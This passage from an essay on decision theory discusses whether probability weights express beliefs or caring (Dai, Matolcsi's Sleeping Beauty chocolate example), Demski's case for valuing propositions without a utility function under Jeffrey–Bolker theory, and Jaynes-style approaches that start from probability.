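- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
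- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each.

Dai worries that the weights an agent assigns before observing anything are arbitrary. One proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could produce, but a program's length depends on the programming language. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because arbitrary values trouble us less than arbitrary beliefs. Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch, also read probability as how much an agent cares about each branch.

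A commenter objected that we could then put all the weight on worlds where everything goes well for us. Dai replied that people don't do this because it isn't what they care about, just as they don't assign infinite utility to everything. If you wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets after someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you already care about the many worlds in which the tickets lose.

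This answers the objection, and Bolker's equations support the reply. If an agent gave more weight to good news without also minding bad news more, its preferences would usually change. *PSA* (2026) makes a simpler complaint, that our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. This seems right for ordinary questions. Whether an egg is rotten doesn't depend on how much the cook cares.

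The mathematician David Matolcsi defends a recent version of the caring view. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, argues that the odds at which someone would bet can depend on their values even when they know all the chances. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each time a drug makes her forget being awake. When she wakes, she can choose a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece of chocolate with a known probability *p*, drawn afresh at each awakening. Suppose we call the *p* that makes her indifferent her probability of heads. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the answer is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, the two options are equal when

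½ = ½·*p* + ½·(1 − (1 − *p*)²)

which makes *p* about 38%.

One could reply that this only shows that chocolate is a poor way to measure belief, as money was in Savage's theory. Matolcsi partly agrees. He still uses probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, by imagining a prize that nothing on Earth affects, such as a happy planet appearing far away. He gives up probabilities only for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, where the value of an extra planet might depend on the answer.

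In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi treats the weights on worlds as part of his values. He gives only about 0.1% of the weight to worlds chosen for their simple mathematical laws, and the rest to others, such as the most dramatic worlds. But he sees an orderly world with no dragons, so he can do little for the most dramatic worlds. He roughly guesses that about 99% of his decisions' influence comes from improving mathematically simple worlds. On this view, an agent cares about many worlds and uses evidence to learn which of them its decisions can affect.

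If probability is a form of caring, an agent's goal includes its probability weights as well as its utilities. The agent waiting for news has one attitude that we can describe in two ways, and there is no further fact about whether it minds bad news as much as it enjoys good news or three times as much. The goal is then still a complete guide to choice, but two agents with different probabilities cannot share the same goal.

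### Value without a utility function

Abram Demski accepts that agents value things but doubts that they need a utility function. A utility function is usually taken to give a value to each complete description of the universe, and the agent values anything less specific by averaging. Demski objects that an agent would then need to know physics before it could value a friend or a painting, because its utility function would have to specify which arrangements of particles contain them. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the agent can value "my friend visits" directly. Its valuations must still average correctly, but they don't have to be derived from the values of complete descriptions, and Bolker's axioms don't require any complete descriptions to exist.

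Demski also gives an example in which no program could calculate the utility of a whole world. An agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks each day can report 10 when it finds a press, but it can never report −10, because the agent might press the button later. The agent can still calculate expectations. Suppose it thinks it has a 1/4 chance of pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance that it never will. The expected value is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent should press it immediately.

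One commenter replied that the expectations can be impossible to calculate too. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random at the start, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program finishes in exactly n steps. Anyone can simulate as many days as they like, but no method can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed, because no method can determine in general which programs finish. The commenter also doubted that anyone needs such utility functions, and noted that an agent with one may have no best plan. Demski answered that he wanted to allow every coherent preference to avoid ruling out some that people have, and that an agent could aim to limit its losses instead of finding the best plan.

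The same commenter thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory solved too little of the problem about physics. It doesn't specify what language the propositions are in or how an agent should revise its valuations as its concepts change. Someone could also keep a utility function, define it over people or paintings, and let the agent learn later what they are made of. This is a good reply to the claim that we must abandon utility functions, but it doesn't refute Demski's weaker claim that we can do without them.

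Other commenters consulted their own experience. One said that they judge an action by thinking about how likely its results are and how good each would be, and that accepting the Jeffrey–Bolker theory would mean pretending they hadn't done this. Another found no separation between beliefs and values when choosing between a video game, work and the piano. When one option became less attractive, it felt to them like learning what that option would involve. These reports conflict, but both concern how people reach their valuations, while the theory's axioms apply to the valuations themselves, however people reach them.

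An observer can nearly always reconstruct a utility function mathematically. Samet and Schmeidler describe how to treat propositions as sets of states and derive a utility for each state, roughly by taking the ratio of *P*·*V* to *P* over smaller and smaller sets. But each value of *c* gives a different utility function. On Demski's view, we don't have to decide which of these is the agent's real goal, because the goal consists of the agent's valuations of propositions, which depend on its beliefs and change as it learns. We can still say what the agent would rather have happen, but we can't point to a fixed set of values for complete worlds that all its valuations estimate.

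### Starting from probability

Another commenter rejected the conclusion that probability and utility are inseparable and preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes derived the laws of probability from conditions for consistent reasoning, without mentioning preferences. He noticed that probability and utility have equal roles in decisions, but *An Outline of the Bayesian Decision Theory* (2015) reports that he ultimately concluded decision theory can't be fundamental because it lacked comparable principles.

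*An Outline of the Bayesian Decision Theory* tries to derive Daniel Bernoulli's utility function, in which utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, from a requirement of consistency. This leaves open only how to decide whether one spread of possible utilities is better than another. If the derivation succeeded, an observer would know the agent's utilities in advance and could infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. But a formula for the utility of money doesn't measure how much the agent waiting for news minds bad news, or how much less Mr. Smith would enjoy money as a widower.

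We can't use consistency alone to choose between the two descriptions either, since both obey the laws of probability. Jaynes also held that the same information should always lead to the same probabilities. If the agent's information supported a 30% probability of good news, then by this principle a rational agent should assign it 30%, and we could work out the rest of the description from the ranking. But we would still need a reason to think that this agent believes what it should.

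Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* questions the orthodox assumption that preference is the fundamental concept of decision theory. He thinks an alternative lets theorists change one part of the theory in response to a problem case without starting again, though he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. If preferences result from beliefs and desires, it isn't surprising that different combinations of the two can produce the same ranking, and the fact that Bolker's equations allow this doesn't show that belief and desire are the same thing.

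Starting from probability keeps the strongest sense of "goal". The agent has utilities that are separate from its beliefs, and there is a fact about how much it minds bad news compared with how much it enjoys good news.
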